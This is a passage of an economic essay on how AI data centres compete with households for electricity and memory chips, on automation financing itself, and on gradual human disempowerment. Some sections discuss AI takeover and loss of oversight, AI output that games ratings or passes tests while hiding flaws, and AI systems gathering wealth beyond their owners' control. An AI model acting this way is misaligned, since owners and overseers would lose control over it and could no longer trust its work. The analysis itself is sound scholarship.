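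Computing in orbit is still a small experiment. Google's chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time, because space has no air or water to carry off their heat, and the radiators needed instead are among the heaviest parts of the satellite. The astronomer Aaron Boley told KALW that each tonne in orbit takes ten to thirty tonnes of fuel to launch. If the cost falls far enough, computing in orbit would limit how much chip owners bid against households for power on Earth, because no owner would pay more for that power than it cost to run the same chips in space.

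In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) disputes the view that advanced AI would leave Earth alone because there is so much more energy elsewhere. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence collecting all the rest would give up almost nothing by sparing it. Yudkowsky argues that this is no reason to expect it to do so, just as Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, does not send a stranger $77, an equally tiny fraction of his wealth.

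The comparison is a good answer to anyone who relies on the generosity of AI systems, but it fits less well if people still own the land where the sunlight falls. Someone who already has $77 doesn't need a gift from Arnault, and courts and police would stop him from taking the money. People could keep Earth's sunlight in the same way only if their governments could enforce property rights against AI systems far more capable than the governments themselves.

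## Data centres and households as rival buyers of electricity and memory chips

Data centres and homes draw power from the same stations and lines, so their competition for electricity is easier to measure than any competition for land. Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh the world used that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Electricity use grew by 17% in 2025 across all data centres and by 50% in those built mainly for AI. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand. These totals include centres that store photographs and stream films, so they overstate what AI uses.

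Data centres use a larger share of electricity in the United States. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that they used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, and projects that they will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%. These figures combine shipments of servers and chips with the power each type draws. The 2030 share would be 9.5% if all the low assumptions held and 15.3% if all the high ones did. In Virginia, data centres already use more than 20% of electricity.

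Electricity use by homes and other businesses should grow too, by 24% between 2024 and 2030 according to the grid forecasts that Smith and colleagues cite, but their share of the country's total would still fall. Whether households can afford the electricity they need depends on its price.

### What goes into an electricity bill

A household's electricity bill mainly covers generation, capacity and networks. Generation is the electricity itself, including the fuel. Capacity is the payment power stations receive for being available when demand peaks, whether or not they run. Networks are the long-distance transmission lines and the local wires.

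PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Wholesale power there cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026). Generation made up $72.68 of this, transmission $19.88 and capacity $19.61. Virginia's regulator treats 1,000 kilowatt-hours, or one megawatt-hour, as a typical household's monthly use, so these figures are also roughly what that household's monthly supply costs before local distribution.

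A new data centre can raise or lower households' electricity bills. Suppose a small grid sells a million megawatt-hours a year. Its plants and wires cost $60 million a year however much they are used, and fuel costs $40 per megawatt-hour, so the average price is $100 per megawatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 200,000 megawatt-hours a year. The operator has to run some older, less efficient plants, which raises the average fuel cost to $45. But the fixed costs are spread over more sales and fall from $60 to $50 per megawatt-hour, so the price falls to $95. If the grid had no spare capacity and needed new plants and lines costing $30 million a year, the price would rise to $120 instead.

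### The capacity auctions at PJM

PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, based on its own forecast of peak demand. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the price per megawatt per day rose from $28.92 for the year starting in mid-2024 to $269.92 for the next. The following three prices were $329.17, $333.44 and, in July 2026, $325, all at a cap that PJM had agreed with the states' governors. Without the cap, the July price would have been $554.72, according to PJM's simulation.

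Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much of this is due to data centres by recalculating each auction without their existing and forecast demand. For the year starting in mid-2027, Monitoring Analytics (2026) found that including data centres raised the total by $6.5 billion, or 65.5%. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in July's auction, and for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion over four auctions.

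Households won't pay all of that. Businesses, including the data centres themselves, pay part of it, and utilities with their own power stations or long-term contracts don't pay the auction price on everything they use (PJM, 2026). The estimate also assumes that the same power stations would have been on offer if demand had been lower, though owners who expected less demand might have closed more of them. Closures contributed to the shortage. Hammer notes in *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States* that more than nine gigawatts shut between 2023 and 2025, and that PJM began giving wind and solar less credit for being available at the peak.

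The monitor's figure for actual costs in early 2026 is more useful for judging household bills. Data centres' effect on the capacity market accounted for $11.11 of the $114.50 cost of a megawatt-hour, more than half of the capacity charge. The estimate excludes any effect on generation or transmission costs. Generation costs rose sharply over the year, but the monitor attributes most of that increase to congested lines and fuel, and doesn't say how much of the congestion data centres caused.

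### Why other studies find lower prices

The most careful study of past bills reaches the opposite conclusion. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a paper from the electricity industry's research institute EPRI, covers US states from 2015 to 2024. Simply comparing states would mislead if data centres chose places where power was going to stay cheap, so the paper uses the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan assigned to each state. Companies later laid fibre-optic cable along those highways, which attracted data centres. The old road plan should have little other influence on today's electricity prices once population and the size of the economy are taken into account.

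They found that data centres lowered household electricity prices by about 6% for the average customer between 2019 and 2024. They attribute this to the effect shown in the $95 example and to new power stations often having been cheaper than existing ones. The highway plan predicts data centres only weakly, but a test designed for this problem still rules out a price increase. States with long highways may also differ in other ways that affect the cost of power.

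Other work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, by Wiser and colleagues, found that retail electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. This is a correlation, so it can't show that growth held prices down. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, says that the pattern did not hold in the PJM region.

Timing explains much of the disagreement. The data used by Watten and colleagues end before June 2025, when PJM's first very high capacity price took effect. Before then, many grids had spare capacity, and inflation-adjusted US electricity prices were flat on average from 2021 to 2024. California built few data centres relative to its electricity demand, but its prices rose much faster, mainly because of wildfire costs.

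A comparison between states can also miss costs that states share. If data centres in Virginia raise the capacity price in New Jersey as well, the gap between the two states' prices doesn't show the increase. Watten and colleagues looked for effects on neighbouring states and found none, but they say their method was quite weak for that test. They also warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their main result.

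Two studies that include 2025 find price increases. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine examined 385 data centres and the 42 utilities that serve them, and estimated what prices would have been without the centres. According to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, they found that data centres added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to household prices between 2020 and 2025, about 4% of the total rise. The increases came with centres that rent space to other firms, and the researchers saw no clear increase from centres owned by the largest technology companies.

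Researchers at Cornell University studied four large US grids over the same years. They estimate that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas, but hardly at all in New York, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*. The effect on bills is much smaller, because wholesale power is only part of a bill and many utilities buy it under long contracts.

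### How much this costs a household

The forecasts are higher than most estimates for the past. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled the Texas grid in 2030 with all 371 data centres announced there. Household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October. About two thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission. If developers could build gas plants next to the data centres, the increase would be 0.92 cents. Location matters because transmission lines into some areas are already full. Without new infrastructure, adding five gigawatts of load near Houston would leave 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet in a season, while adding the same load at Childress, in the north-west, would leave more than 500 times as much.

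ConsumerAffairs' *How much are data centers affecting your electric bill?* cites research that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average US electricity bill by about 8% by 2030, and by more than 25% in central and northern Virginia.

The table converts these results into monthly amounts for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Where a study gives only a percentage, the amount is that percentage of an assumed $150 bill.

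| Place and period | Source | Change in monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| US states, 2019–2024 | Watten and colleagues | about $10 lower |
| 42 US utilities, 2020–2025 | Market Business News | $1.70 higher |
| PJM, first half of 2026, capacity only | Monitoring Analytics | $11 higher, if fully passed on |
| Texas, summer 2030 | Zhou and colleagues | $9 to $16 higher |
| US average, 2030 | ConsumerAffairs | $12 higher |
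| Central and northern Virginia, 2030 | ConsumerAffairs | over $37 higher |

For a household with an income of $3,000 a month, $11 is about 0.4% of its budget and $37 is a little over 1%. These amounts would not push an average family into poverty, but a family that already struggles to pay for heating would notice them. The Cornell researchers looked at households that spend over 6% of their income on energy. Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* that the share of such households grew 76% more in rural areas than in cities.

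Some bills have risen faster than data centres alone can explain. In June 2025, a typical monthly bill from the New Jersey utility PSE&G rose by $26.87. The state's regulator called the capacity auction the main cause but didn't work out how much of the increase data centres caused.

### Who pays for new plants and lines

Utilities often divide the cost of new lines according to how much power customers used in the past. A data centre that doesn't exist yet has used none, so existing customers pay for the lines it will need. The Cornell researchers attribute $8.25 billion of grid spending in 2025 to data centres, which paid $3.12 billion of it.

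Households on the four grids were billed for over $16 billion of grid spending but caused just under $3.5 billion of it. Even if households covered the entire share that data centres left unpaid, that would explain less than half of the gap. The formulas evidently favour other large users too.

In March 2026, seven companies including Amazon, Google and OpenAI signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centres need. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because one auction sets a single price for everybody. He wants data centres to bring their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts.

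PJM has moved partly in that direction. It plans a one-off purchase of 6,831 megawatts, the amount by which July's auction fell short of its target. Maryland's consumer advocate estimated that the original plan could cost households up to $10.63 a month at one utility and 39 cents at another. Phillips, in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, explains that PJM proposed in October to divide the cost according to the growth in large users' demand. The purchase would open in March 2027 at the earliest. The regular auction was still due in December, and Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reports that the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone it until data centres were removed from the forecast.

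Six states have recently set special terms for very large electricity users. A common term is a minimum payment, which a data centre owes even if it uses less power than it asked for. Without such a rule, a cancelled project can leave other customers paying for its substation. Good terms might even lower other customers' bills. By its own estimate, the Indiana utility NIPSCO could eventually save households $7 to $9 a month through its agreements with data centres.

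Many towns have gone further and temporarily stopped new data centres, and legislators in several states have proposed bans. Roughly 70% of Americans oppose having a data centre built near them. Local opposition has helped get some major projects cancelled, according to the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS. A ban can spare a town the noise and the diesel generators, but it does little to limit the town's electricity bills if the data centre opens elsewhere on the same grid. Maryland has hardly any of the data centres that are driving PJM's costs, yet PJM's rules assign Maryland customers $2 billion of the cost of transmission built for those data centres.

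### Water and land

Data centres compete with households for water within a river basin or aquifer, so national totals are a poor measure of the effect on households. A centre that cools its servers by evaporating water could be a small town's largest water customer while using a negligible share of the country's supply. Unlike electricity, water is expensive to move over long distances, so plentiful rain in another state doesn't relieve a local shortage.

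Data centres use a lot of electricity in a small space. According to the IEA, by 2027 a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Supplying all US data centres with solar power in 2030 would take about 1.6 million acres of panels, assuming each acre produces 400 megawatt-hours a year. That is less than 2% of the cropland that fed American draft animals in 1915. Solar farms on that scale would matter to some farming districts and to tenant farmers whose landlords lease the fields for solar panels instead, but they would hardly affect the national food supply.

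### Memory chips

Phones, laptops and servers all need working memory called DRAM. AI chips use a specialised form, high-bandwidth memory, in which manufacturers stack layers of DRAM to move data faster. The same few companies make both, and they have been prioritising the advanced memory that AI servers need, which leaves less capacity for ordinary DRAM. By late 2025, demand from AI data centres exceeded supply and DRAM prices had surged, according to *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) by IDC, a firm that tracks the electronics market.

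The effect soon reached consumers. Dell, Lenovo, HP, Asus and Acer confirmed computer price increases, and TechSpot reported that manufacturers were preparing for rises of up to 8%. In February, IDC (2026) forecast that companies would ship 12.9% fewer smartphones this year but earn only 0.5% less from them, which implies that the average phone would sell for about 14% more. Some of the increase may come from manufacturers dropping their cheapest models, but that would still leave people who would have bought one worse off. Even with the recovery that IDC expects in 2027 and 2028, phone shipments in 2028 would be about 7% below their 2025 level.

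Households can gain from sharing the fixed costs of electricity with data centres, but they get no such benefit with memory chips, so chips are a clearer case of machines' owners outbidding them. But a 14% increase adds only $56 to the price of a $400 phone, or about $1.60 a month over three years. The same increase takes a larger share of a family's income in poorer countries, where a phone may be the family's only computer.

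IDC (2026) blames the shortage on both AI demand and the producers' "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that they have held back expansion to protect their profits. High prices encourage companies to build more factories, but a handful of producers can gain from building them slowly. IDC expects shortages in important parts of the market to last beyond 2027 and doesn't expect memory prices to return to their 2025 level within its forecast period.

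### A supply lag that could last for years

So far, both shortages look more like delays in supply than a permanent transfer of resources. People can build more power stations, power lines and memory factories, whereas the supply of land on Korinek's island is fixed. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which followed US counties from 2010 to 2024, finds a "grid construction lag" three years after the first data centres arrive.

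A delay can last a long time if demand keeps growing. In the forecast by Smith and colleagues, US data centres' electricity use doubles about every three and a half years. By the time builders caught up with today's demand, demand would have nearly doubled. More efficient chips may not solve this. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but total consumption keeps rising because people have found so many new and more demanding uses.

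New supply doesn't guarantee a return to the old prices either. Zhou and colleagues' estimate of 1.64 cents already assumes that Texas builds the plants and lines it needs. But many announced data centres may never open, and in *From data centres to higher electricity prices*, Klement expects this to keep bills reasonable. If the projects do go ahead, generation could cost 20% to 60% more by the end of 2028, according to the study he summarises, by economists at the Dallas Fed and the University of California, Davis.

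That uncertainty slows construction, because an investor who builds a power station for data centres that never open may lose money. Even after three PJM auctions in a row ended in very high capacity prices, July's auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new and upgraded generation, PJM reports, less than a tenth of the shortfall.

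## Whether machine production can grow without human workers or customers

An investor who builds a power station needs somebody to buy the power, and many people think this need for customers protects workers from full automation. If machines take the jobs, they argue, nobody will have wages to buy what the machines make, so the owners will either go bankrupt or find a way to keep people paid.

### Who would buy the goods

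The objection that machine production needs human customers has some force. Household purchases make up two thirds of American spending in Korinek's ledger, and most households pay for them out of wages. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, presents a model in which, under some conditions, people who lose good work can't buy what smart machines produce, and everybody is worse off in the long run. In the model, carefully designed redistribution could prevent this.

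A single firm has little reason to keep workers just so they can buy its products. A carmaker that employs one in a thousand of a country's workers gets back almost none of their wages through sales to them, but it saves the whole wage if it replaces them with machines. Every other firm has the same incentive, even if they all lose customers by acting on it.

Demand can also come from business investment or government purchases instead of household spending. When a mining company buys a robot truck, the truck maker can spend the money on steel, electricity and more robots. During the Second World War, American households' share of spending fell, but factories were busier than before because the government was buying ships and planes.

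Suppose a fleet of robots runs mines, power plants and factories. Each year it produces goods worth 30% of its own value, and a third of those goods replace worn-out robots and equipment. If the owners use the goods worth the remaining 20% for houses and food, the fleet stays the same size. If they use them for more robots instead, the fleet doubles in under four years and is nearly forty times as large after twenty, without any of its output going to households. A lack of customers wouldn't stop this growth, though limited land or energy eventually would.

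Falling wages could still cause a slump during the transition. A chain of bakeries can't switch to making servers when its customers lose their jobs, and owners who are worried about sales may hold on to their money instead of investing it. The objection is right about that danger, but it doesn't show that an economy will always need human customers.

It is harder to see why anybody would want robots that only make more robots. An owner may be saving for a grandchild's house, in which case the spending eventually serves people. A company may expand because it expects its rivals to, and a government may want more drones than its neighbour has. In those cases people still choose the spending, though few may get anything they can use from it. An AI system with its own budget could also keep building even if nobody wanted the result, as on Korinek's island when the machines receive the rent.

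### Automation breakaway

Machines that can build more machines still need someone to finance the work. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could finance itself without any saving from wages, a point they call automation breakaway.

Their economy has three inputs: physical capital (K), human labour (L) and artificial labour (Λ), which is the capacity of AI systems and robots to do workers' tasks. Artificial labour acts like labour in production because it replaces people, but an owner can buy more of it, as with capital. Output is

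Y = K^α × [(1 − β) × a^θ × L^ρ + β × Λ^ρ]^((1 − α)/ρ)

Here β is the share of tasks that artificial labour performs, and a^θ measures how much AI tools help people with the remaining tasks. The exponent α is capital's share of income, and ρ measures how easily artificial labour can substitute for people.

Part of each kind of income is saved. Edhan and Hellman add up the amounts saved from capital income and artificial-labour income, then subtract the investment needed to maintain the whole system and automate further tasks at a given pace. If the result is zero or more, the economy has reached breakaway.

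Automating more tasks can raise total output, which leaves more to save. It also moves income from workers to the owners of artificial labour, which adds to the saving that counts towards breakaway even if total output doesn't grow. This shift in income can outweigh a fall in output.

The table shows an example in which α and ρ are both one half. The economy has 100 units of capital, 100 of human labour and 64 of artificial labour, and AI tools don't help people with their tasks. The owners of capital and artificial labour save 30% of their income. A tenth of the capital and artificial labour wears out each year, which costs 16.4 to replace. Automating further tasks costs more as fewer remain.

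| Share of tasks automated | 20% | 40% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 96 | 92 | 82 |
| Workers' income | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Income from capital and artificial labour | 56 | 62 | 77 |
| Saving from that income | 16.8 | 18.6 | 23.1 |
| Investment needed | 17.5 | 17.9 | 25.4 |
| Surplus without workers' saving | −0.7 | +0.7 | −2.3 |

When machines do 20% of the tasks, workers' savings have to cover part of the investment. At 40%, the owners can pay for all of it, even though output is lower because the artificial labour here is less productive than the people it replaces. With 150 units of artificial labour instead of 64, each newly automated task would raise output. Higher output and the owners' greater ability to fund investment would then both bring breakaway closer.

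Breakaway can be temporary. In this illustration, it begins when machines do about 30% of tasks and ends at about 86%, because the last tasks are very expensive to automate. Edhan and Hellman call breakaway viable if the surplus persists as automation advances. They allow the required pace to slow near the end, which could prevent the second shortfall.

They treat that pace as given, so they don't explain why owners would keep replacing workers with something less productive. A firm might do so if it gained at other firms' expense, but the model would need to show that. The result is best read as a warning that automation wouldn't necessarily run out of funds and stop if output fell.

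Breakaway can also happen whether or not workers' total income falls. Adding artificial labour always raises the saving that finances automation, but it lowers workers' total income only if people and machines are close enough substitutes. If capital receives a third of income, the elasticity of substitution between people and machines has to be above 3 for workers' total income to fall.

Many people could also keep their jobs for a long time. If every job consists of ten essential tasks and needs a person until machines can do all ten, about 65% of jobs still need a person when machines can do 90% of tasks, and about 10% do when machines can do 99%. This assumes machines learn tasks in random order, but they may learn all of a call centre worker's tasks before any of a plumber's. As jobs disappear, workers' total income can shrink towards zero even while average pay in the remaining jobs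 holds steady or rises.

Investors may also stop relying on workers' savings before they have to. Edhan and Hellman assume that outside money costs more than a firm's own earnings and that switching sources of finance quickly is expensive. An investor who expects wages to shrink would therefore start using less of workers' savings while they were still worth using.

### When only workers save

In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), Sachs and Kotlikoff reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how automation affects saving. In their model, everybody lives for two periods. Young people do unskilled work and save part of their pay by investing it in machines and in their own skills. When they are old, they live on the return from both and leave no inheritance.

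Sachs and Kotlikoff then model an unexpected tenfold rise in machine productivity. Because machines do the same work as the young, the unskilled wage falls from 5.10 to 2.53. The old, who own the machines and have the skills to run them, earn more and spend all of the gain.

The young earn only half as much, so they save less, and the next generation starts with fewer machines and fewer skilled people. This lowers wages further, until the economy settles with less machinery and fewer skilled workers than before. By then skilled workers earn ten times as much as unskilled workers, whereas the two groups used to earn the same. Every generation is worse off except the one that was already old when the machines improved.

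The two models differ mainly in who saves. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, nobody invests the money that moves from wages to machine owners, while in Edhan and Hellman's, some of it pays for more machines. Machine production grows more slowly if owners consume all their income and faster if they reinvest it all, though they then get nothing for themselves.

The evidence mostly favours Edhan and Hellman. In Allen's account of industrial Britain, savings from profits and rents, not wages, paid for the mills. In the United States, at a saving rate of 3.8%, all households combined would save roughly $0.9 trillion a year, while private investment is $5.7 trillion a year. Even if all that saving came from wages, it would pay for less than a sixth of the investment. Some of the rest comes from abroad, so these figures don't show that the country has reached breakaway. But a collapse in workers'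 saving alone probably wouldn't stop the building of machines.

It could still hurt people's ability to invest in themselves. A young worker who can't save for a nursing course gets no help from a technology company's profits unless someone lends or gives her the money. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found in *Robots* that more productive robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots do harm but large ones eventually leave people better off. As in the earlier paper, a government could make every generation better off by transferring some of the windfall from the old to the young.

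### Competition and delegated decisions

A machine economy that pays for its own growth could still produce mainly what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how it might stop doing so even if no AI system rebels and nobody intends the change.

One argument uses the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas cooperate to supply it because a customer will pay, and the customer can pay mainly because she also does useful work. If AI replaces that work, money stops flowing to workers by default, and their preferences have less influence on what the economy produces.

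Competition would leave firms little choice but to replace workers with AI. AI systems can work without rest, and a firm can copy a trained system for the cost of the computers, whereas a new employee may need years of training. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that mostly don't apply to software. Kulveit and colleagues expect a firm that insists on close human supervision to lose business to one that doesn't.

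Managers would then hand over decisions as well as tasks. One AI system might choose a supermarket's suppliers and staff, and another might recommend what its customers buy. As these decisions become faster and more complicated, people find them harder to check. People also lose some of their means of protest, since a strike has no effect on an employer who doesn't need the strikers, and a boycott has little effect if the boycotters were already spending very little.

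Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that closely match relative and absolute decline. In the milder one, people stay rich through investments or public payments, but a growing part of the economy builds computers for purposes unrelated to people. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy appears wealthy. The owners of machines may outbid them for land and energy, and businesses may neglect the supply chains people depend on because serving machines pays better.

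A small human share of the economy wouldn't alone cause that neglect. Suppose an insulin plant costs £50 million a year to run and patients can together pay £60 million. The plant is worth running whether £60 million is a thousandth of the economy or a billionth. It closes if patients' incomes fall until they can pay only £40 million, and then even those who could still afford their doses go without. It also closes if data centres push up the price of power until the plant costs £70 million to run.

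Likewise, farmers still grow hay for America's pleasure horses because the owners pay for it. The argument about supply chains therefore depends on a loss of income or a rise in energy prices happening first. The effects of either could then spread, because a plant that closes stops supplying all its customers at once.

The claim that delegation leads to loss of control also needs more support. A pension fund that lets software choose its shares has delegated a decision, but the pensioners still receive the returns. Delegation becomes dangerous when people can't tell whether the software is doing what they wanted, or can't take back the power to decide.

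### The hollow economy

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat checking the work of AI systems as the central problem. They expect the cost of doing a task to fall quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result to fall much more slowly, because it takes experienced people's time. Firms then have reason to use unchecked work, as long as someone else bears most of the cost when it goes wrong.

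They write the amount of harmful output as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L_a

L_a is the amount of work that AI systems do, s is the share that people can check, and τ is how closely the systems follow what people want. X is the amount of unchecked work multiplied by 1 − τ. Suppose AI systems do 100 units of work, people can check 30 of them, and τ is 90%. Then X is 10% of the 70 unchecked units, or 7. If the systems do 1,000 units and people can still check only 30, X rises to 97. If τ also falls to 80%, X rises to 194.

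This output uses up electricity, chips and other resources that people could have consumed or invested. It looks like success at first. A tutoring program might keep pupils happy by giving them the answers, so its ratings rise while they learn less. An AI programmer might write code that passes every test but contains a serious security flaw. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output soars while people get less and less real use from it. They expect it to end in a sudden breakdown when the hidden faults are discovered. They compare this to the collapse of the property company Zillow's home-buying business in 2021, after its pricing software overvalued houses.

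GDP probably wouldn't rise as much as they suggest. Their examples of busy but useless activity include automated lawsuits and high-speed trading. If one firm's software sues another firm, the legal costs are business expenses, which GDP doesn't count separately. Faulty software is a better example, because national accounts count a firm's software purchases as investment. Buyers also learn. A school can stop paying for a tutoring program once its exam results fall, so waste builds up only if it takes a long time to notice or if someone other than the buyer bears it.

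Catalini and colleagues think people can avoid the hollow economy. They recommend tools that make AI systems' actions easier to inspect, faster training for human experts, AI systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody is checking, and laws that make firms pay for damage they cause. They also dispute Restrepo's view that the economy would do fine without human workers, because they expect people to be needed to set goals and check results. That would give some people valuable work, but there wouldn't be enough of it for everyone if a few experts could supervise very large numbers of machines.

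Catalini and colleagues also ask whether output that is useless to people is necessarily wasted. Their measure of welfare adds the benefit people get from consumption to λ times the benefit AI systems get from the resources they use. If λ is zero, AI systems are tools and anything they use for their own ends is a loss, which the paper calls the parasite view. If λ is one, AI systems are humanity's successors and their consumption counts as much as people's. On this successor view, the complete disappearance of human consumption could be acceptable if the machines benefited enough, even though people would still go hungry.

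### Owners who lose control

All of these arguments are weaker if people own the machines. The owners would receive the income and could spend it on food, houses and holidays, so producers would still have a reason to supply them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed this objection with Wiblin in August 2025. He said he had no conclusive account of how people would lose even a small permanent income from their property, but he worried that they would be very vulnerable as owners of an economy they neither ran nor understood.

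Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, gives more detailed reasons to doubt that ownership would be enough. The essay compares people in an AI economy to European aristocrats at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the land, then the main form of capital, and largely controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had lost most of their relative power, in some countries without violence.

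One reason was that the valuable kind of capital changed. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and a landowner who kept his money in land missed most of the growth. Spreading money across the whole economy is also difficult, because much of the growth comes from new businesses that outsiders can't invest in. Someone who owns only a stock market index fund today misses the growth of the newest start-ups.

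Even a landowner who rented ground to a factory usually got only part of what it was worth, because the industrialist knew how much the site would earn and the landowner didn't. The industrialist kept the difference and invested it. Beren expects independent AI systems to build up wealth in the same way, from many small gains that their human investors fail to capture.

Small losses can add up when repeated. In the illustration below, the economy doubles ten times, and at each doubling the original owners lose some of their share to newcomers. The illustration leaves out anything the owners consume.

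| Share lost at each doubling | Share left after ten doublings | Wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 926 times |
| 10% | 35% | 357 times |
| 50% | 0.1% | the same |
| 60% | 0.01% | about a tenth |

Their share falls in every row, but they become poorer only if it more than halves each time the economy doubles. Beren guesses that established owners capture less than half of the value in a changing economy, which could put them near that threshold. Still, the essay predicts that people's living standards will rise during the transition, perhaps enormously, while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. As Duvenaud understands it, English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms, but Beren thinks many of their descendants are better off than if industry had never developed.

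Readers argued over the history when Beren reposted the essay as *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this leaves out the families who lost everything to revolution, conquest or land reform.

A larger weakness in the comparison is that the industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were people, as are the founders of today's start-ups. When wealth moves from landowners to founders, some people lose, but people still own all of it. Their total share would fall only if AI systems owned property or controlled it in practice, and the law doesn't currently let them own any. Beren accepts much of this and proposes preventing the development of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. Beren says businesses have little reason to build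 such systems because obedient ones are more useful.

Legal ownership might also give people little control. Shareholders in a large company know far less about it than its managers do, and an investor with a small stake in thousands of companies has little reason to watch any of them closely. Beren expects that if AI systems ran the companies, the gap in knowledge and speed would grow until the owners could no longer supervise them. One reader replied that this wouldn't happen if people had AI systems that were competitive and completely loyal, just as aristocrats would hardly have lost their position if their share of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer. The outcome then depends on whether the systems are loyal, which is hard to check for the reasons Catalini and colleagues give.

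AI systems that didn't need people might still leave people's property alone. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes giving AI systems their own property rights. The systems would then have reason to protect property in general, because seizing people's wealth could damage the capital markets the systems relied on. People could live entirely on income from what they owned.

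In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive writes that property rights would protect people only while AI systems would lose more than they gained by changing the rules. A single system that had surpassed everyone else would not need the existing economy. AI systems might also agree to respect property only among themselves, or only among those able to coordinate far better than people can. These last two possibilities are a serious problem for the argument, because excluding people wouldn't necessarily make AI systems fear for their own property.

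### Resistance along the way

Gradual accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues also tend to describe society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these accounts include feedback that speeds the process up but not feedback that slows it down. Jedlička thinks a lack of opposition is unlikely, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and bring the bank down. Likewise, the expectation that AI will take over most work could set off strikes, new political parties or violent conflict long before it does. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

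The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies would make resistance harder by using their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But they don't show that companies would overcome resistance everywhere. Opposition to data centres has already helped to stop some large projects in the United States, even though their owners are among the richest companies in the world.

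Data centres are unusually easy for a town to block, because they need land, power lines and often a local permit. A town has no similar way to stop an insurance company from replacing its claims staff with software. Workers and voters would need to act through employers or national governments, and their chances of success would depend partly on how much those employers and governments still needed them.

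## Why governments and employers invest in people

Governments pay for schools and hospitals, and employers train beginners, partly because they expect a return. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that most of this spending would stop once AI did people's work better and more cheaply.

"The Intelligence Curse" gives two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people: they bring in taxes and profits, and they can vote out or rebel against those in power. Technology companies, for example, gave programmers free meals and laundry service because rivals might otherwise have hired them. The paper argues that AGI would weaken both reasons. Its title comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do badly by their citizens.

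### The intelligence curse, step by step

1. AI does most work more cheaply than people do, so income moves from wages to the owners of AI. (Economic)
2. Governments get most of their revenue by taxing those owners, and companies make their profits with few staff. (Economic)
3. Schooling and health care no longer add enough to revenue or profits to cover their cost. (Economic)
4. Machines replace soldiers, police and officials, so leaders can stay in power without people's cooperation. (Military and political)
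5. Leaders spend less on people. (Assumes that they care only about revenue and security)
6. Governments that would like to keep spending cut back too, because they fear falling behind rivals that put the money into AI. (Assumes that security outweighs everything else)

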